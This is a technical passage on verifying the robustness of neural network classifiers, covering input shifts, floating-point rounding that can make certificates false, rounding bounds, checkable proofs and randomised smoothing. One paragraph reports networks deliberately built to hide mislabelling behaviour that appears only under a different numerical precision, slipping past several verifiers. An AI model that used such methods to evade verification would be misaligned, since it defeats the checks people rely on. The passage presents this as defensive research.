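A shift is easier to handle than its ℓ2 size suggests, because it has only one or two parameters. Let q₁ be the image q moved one pixel to the right. If software fills in fractional shifts by linear interpolation, a shift of t pixels, with t between 0 and 1, gives

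qₜ = (1 − t)q + t·q₁.

These images form a straight line segment in the 784-dimensional input space. A verifier can follow the segment from one linear region to the next and check the margin's affine formula in each. The segment usually crosses far fewer regions than a ball of radius 6.32 would contain. Rotation is harder to verify because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. The rotated images lie on a curve, which the verifier has to enclose in a simpler set.

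Neither guarantee implies the other, because a proof for the segment does not cover a shifted image with faint noise added, and a small ball around q does not contain the shifted image.

### Inputs without a certificate

A certificate applies to the ball around one input. The image with the moved stroke lies outside the original image's ball of radius 0.25, so it needs its own certificate even though it shows the same digit.

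Results on a test set can only estimate how often the network would be certifiably right on new images of the same kind. FGP's verified robust accuracy on the MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons was 82% on 100 images. If those images were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would be about 73% to 88%. Fromherz and colleagues say only that they picked arbitrary test images, so the sample may not be random. The interval also would not apply to images from another source, such as a different scanner.

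A fast enough certifier can avoid this problem by checking each input as it arrives. The one in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, by Toby Murray, takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. A successful check would show that the new input's label is stable, but not that the label is correct.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs in earlier sections assume exact real numbers, but computers round after most operations. A verifier's solver normally accepts solutions that satisfy the constraints within a small tolerance, so it can accept a bound that is slightly too high. Rounding also affects the network's output, which can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

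A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can be false for the network as it runs in floating point. Suppose the running example added 10⁸ to the margin and then subtracted it again. In exact arithmetic, this would change nothing, and the robust radius at the origin would still be 2.214. But single-precision numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the margin of 4 at the origin would be lost to rounding. The computed margin would be 0, and the network would give the origin label B, although the certificate guarantees label A.

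Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in a trained network's certificates. They used the MIP verifier and five ways of running the network on ordinary processors and GPUs. They adjusted the brightness of 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images until the verifier barely certified each one as robust. They then found an adversarial example inside the certified ball in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Because the images were deliberately borderline, 82 in 320 is not the failure rate for ordinary test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found label changes inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

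A looser verifier is partly protected from rounding error because its bound usually falls short of the true radius by more than that error. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. Jia and Rinard could still mislead CROWN with a specially built network.

Murray tested this protection on networks whose certificates came from a formally verified program that computes in exact fractions. For ordinary networks run in single precision, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, an attack refuted none of the test images' certificates. The attack succeeded after Murray altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, but the attack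 refuted 24 of those certificates. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding seems a minor problem for an honestly trained network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues showed how serious it can be by building networks that behave normally in one computing environment and mislabel almost everything in another. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another showed the same gap on the same GPU software when the number of images processed at once changed from 10 to 1. Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including MIP and β-CROWN, failed to detect the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. These verifiers are not sound for every program that runs a network, even if they are sound for the mathematical network.

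The verification competition has had the same problem with counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that replaying a counterexample on different hardware could change the network's output enough to make the counterexample invalid. In 2025 the organisers therefore also reported results with a small tolerance. But with a tolerance, one tool can prove the exact property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both contradictory answers can count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns its tool full points but cannot be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

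Ordinary programming errors are a further risk. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples once for α,β-CROWN, 94 times for NeuralSAT and 58 times for nnenum. These totals include both faults, so they are not counts of false "robust" answers.

### Safety margins and bounds on rounding

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the margin. No margin would help in the altered running example, because the origin itself has the wrong label.

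A margin does work if it comes from a proven bound on the rounding. Murray's certifier first bounds the error E that rounding can cause in the margin anywhere in the ball, then requires

margin at q > L·ε + E,

where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. The table shows the effect on verified robust accuracy for ordinary networks in single precision. The last column uses extra measurements from a double-precision run to tighten E.

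| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bound | With tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10. In half precision, which many systems use to save time and memory, the certifier could not certify any input. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover some combined operations on specialised hardware.

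Another approach is to specify the deployed program exactly and verify that program. Szász and colleagues suggest a deterministic environment with a known precision and order of operations, which the verifier follows exactly. Jia and Rinard point to networks that restrict weights and values to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes the numerical error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a C program and applies general software verifiers. This method matches the deployed code most closely but does not yet scale. One of the more reliable tools, ESBMC, gave no wrong answers in its basic setting but solved only 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

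### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that users then have to trust the checker rather than the verifier, and that the checker can be much simpler.

The running example has a short proof of this kind for an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5. In that ball both coordinates lie between −1.5 and 1.5, so the first neuron is always on. The proof splits on the other two neurons and shows that label B is impossible in each case.

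| Neurons on | Label B requires | Inequalities to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | x₂ ≥ 4 | x₂ ≤ 1.5 | Contradiction |
| First and second | 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7 | 3 times x₁ ≤ 1.5, plus x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, a contradiction |
| First and third | 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 3 times x₁ ≤ −1, plus x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5, a contradiction |
| All three | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ −1 | The two conditions themselves | No such input exists |

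Finding the multipliers (3 and 1 in the second row) may take a complex solver, but a program can check them exactly by multiplying and adding fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds that the proof needs at most one more inequality than there are dimensions. A region search in ℓ∞ distance could in principle export the same kind of proof, with one set of multipliers for each region and rival label, plus a proof that the listed regions cover the ball.

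*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format. An independent checker that uses exact arithmetic accepted more than 99% of them. The verifier gave one wrong answer, and its proof record showed which steps could have caused the error. The proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns the network into equations, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), such proofs are also extremely large, which slows the checker and uses a lot of memory.

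A checked proof removes doubt about the verifier's reasoning, but it applies to a network computed in exact arithmetic, while the network in use rounds its calculations. A complete guarantee would also need a bound on the resulting error. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs of "robust" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

### How randomised smoothing differs

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its probabilistic guarantee covers only this smoothed classifier. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the top label has probability p > ½, a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gives the smoothed classifier an ℓ2 radius of at least

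σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations.

At the origin in the running example, with σ = 1, label A has probability p ≈ 0.9866, which gives a radius of 2.213. This is almost the same as the original network's exact radius because nearly all the label changes come from one straight piece of boundary. In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. A typical run of 100,000 samples would support a radius of about 2.18 with 99.9% confidence, so the procedure may be wrong for up to one input in a thousand.

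The smoothed classifier can label a point differently from the original network. The original network gives the point (1, 3.5) label A, with a margin of 0.5. With σ = 1, about 56% of the point's noisy copies get label B, so the smoothed classifier returns B.

Unlike region search, smoothing uses only the network's predicted labels, so it works for networks without linear regions and its computation time does not depend on the number of regions. However, each prediction requires many network evaluations. Someone who must deploy an existing network unchanged cannot use a smoothing certificate for it.

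### Exact answers as a test of other methods

Exact certificates can be useful even when the ball is too small to indicate much about safety in use. When an attack finds no adversarial example and a verifier finds no proof, they can show whether the attack missed an example or the verifier failed on a robust image. In Murray's CIFAR-10 experiment, attacks refuted robustness for 33.4% of the test images, and the certifier that ignores rounding proved it for about 46%, leaving 20.5% undecided. Murray suspects that the Lipschitz bound is too loose. An exact verifier could settle each of those images if it could handle the network.

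On smaller networks, the MIP verifier certified more images than the best earlier verifiers and found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack, for every training method and architecture in its experiments. Exact results also make comparisons between training methods fairer. Without them, one method may look better than another only because its networks suit a particular loose verifier.

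Most of the limits above matter less when evaluating attacks. We can still tell whether an attack missed the nearest label change, even if ℓ2 distance doesn't match human perception or the original label was wrong. Rounding errors of about one part in a million cannot explain an attack distance that is 10% too large. The main restriction is still network size.
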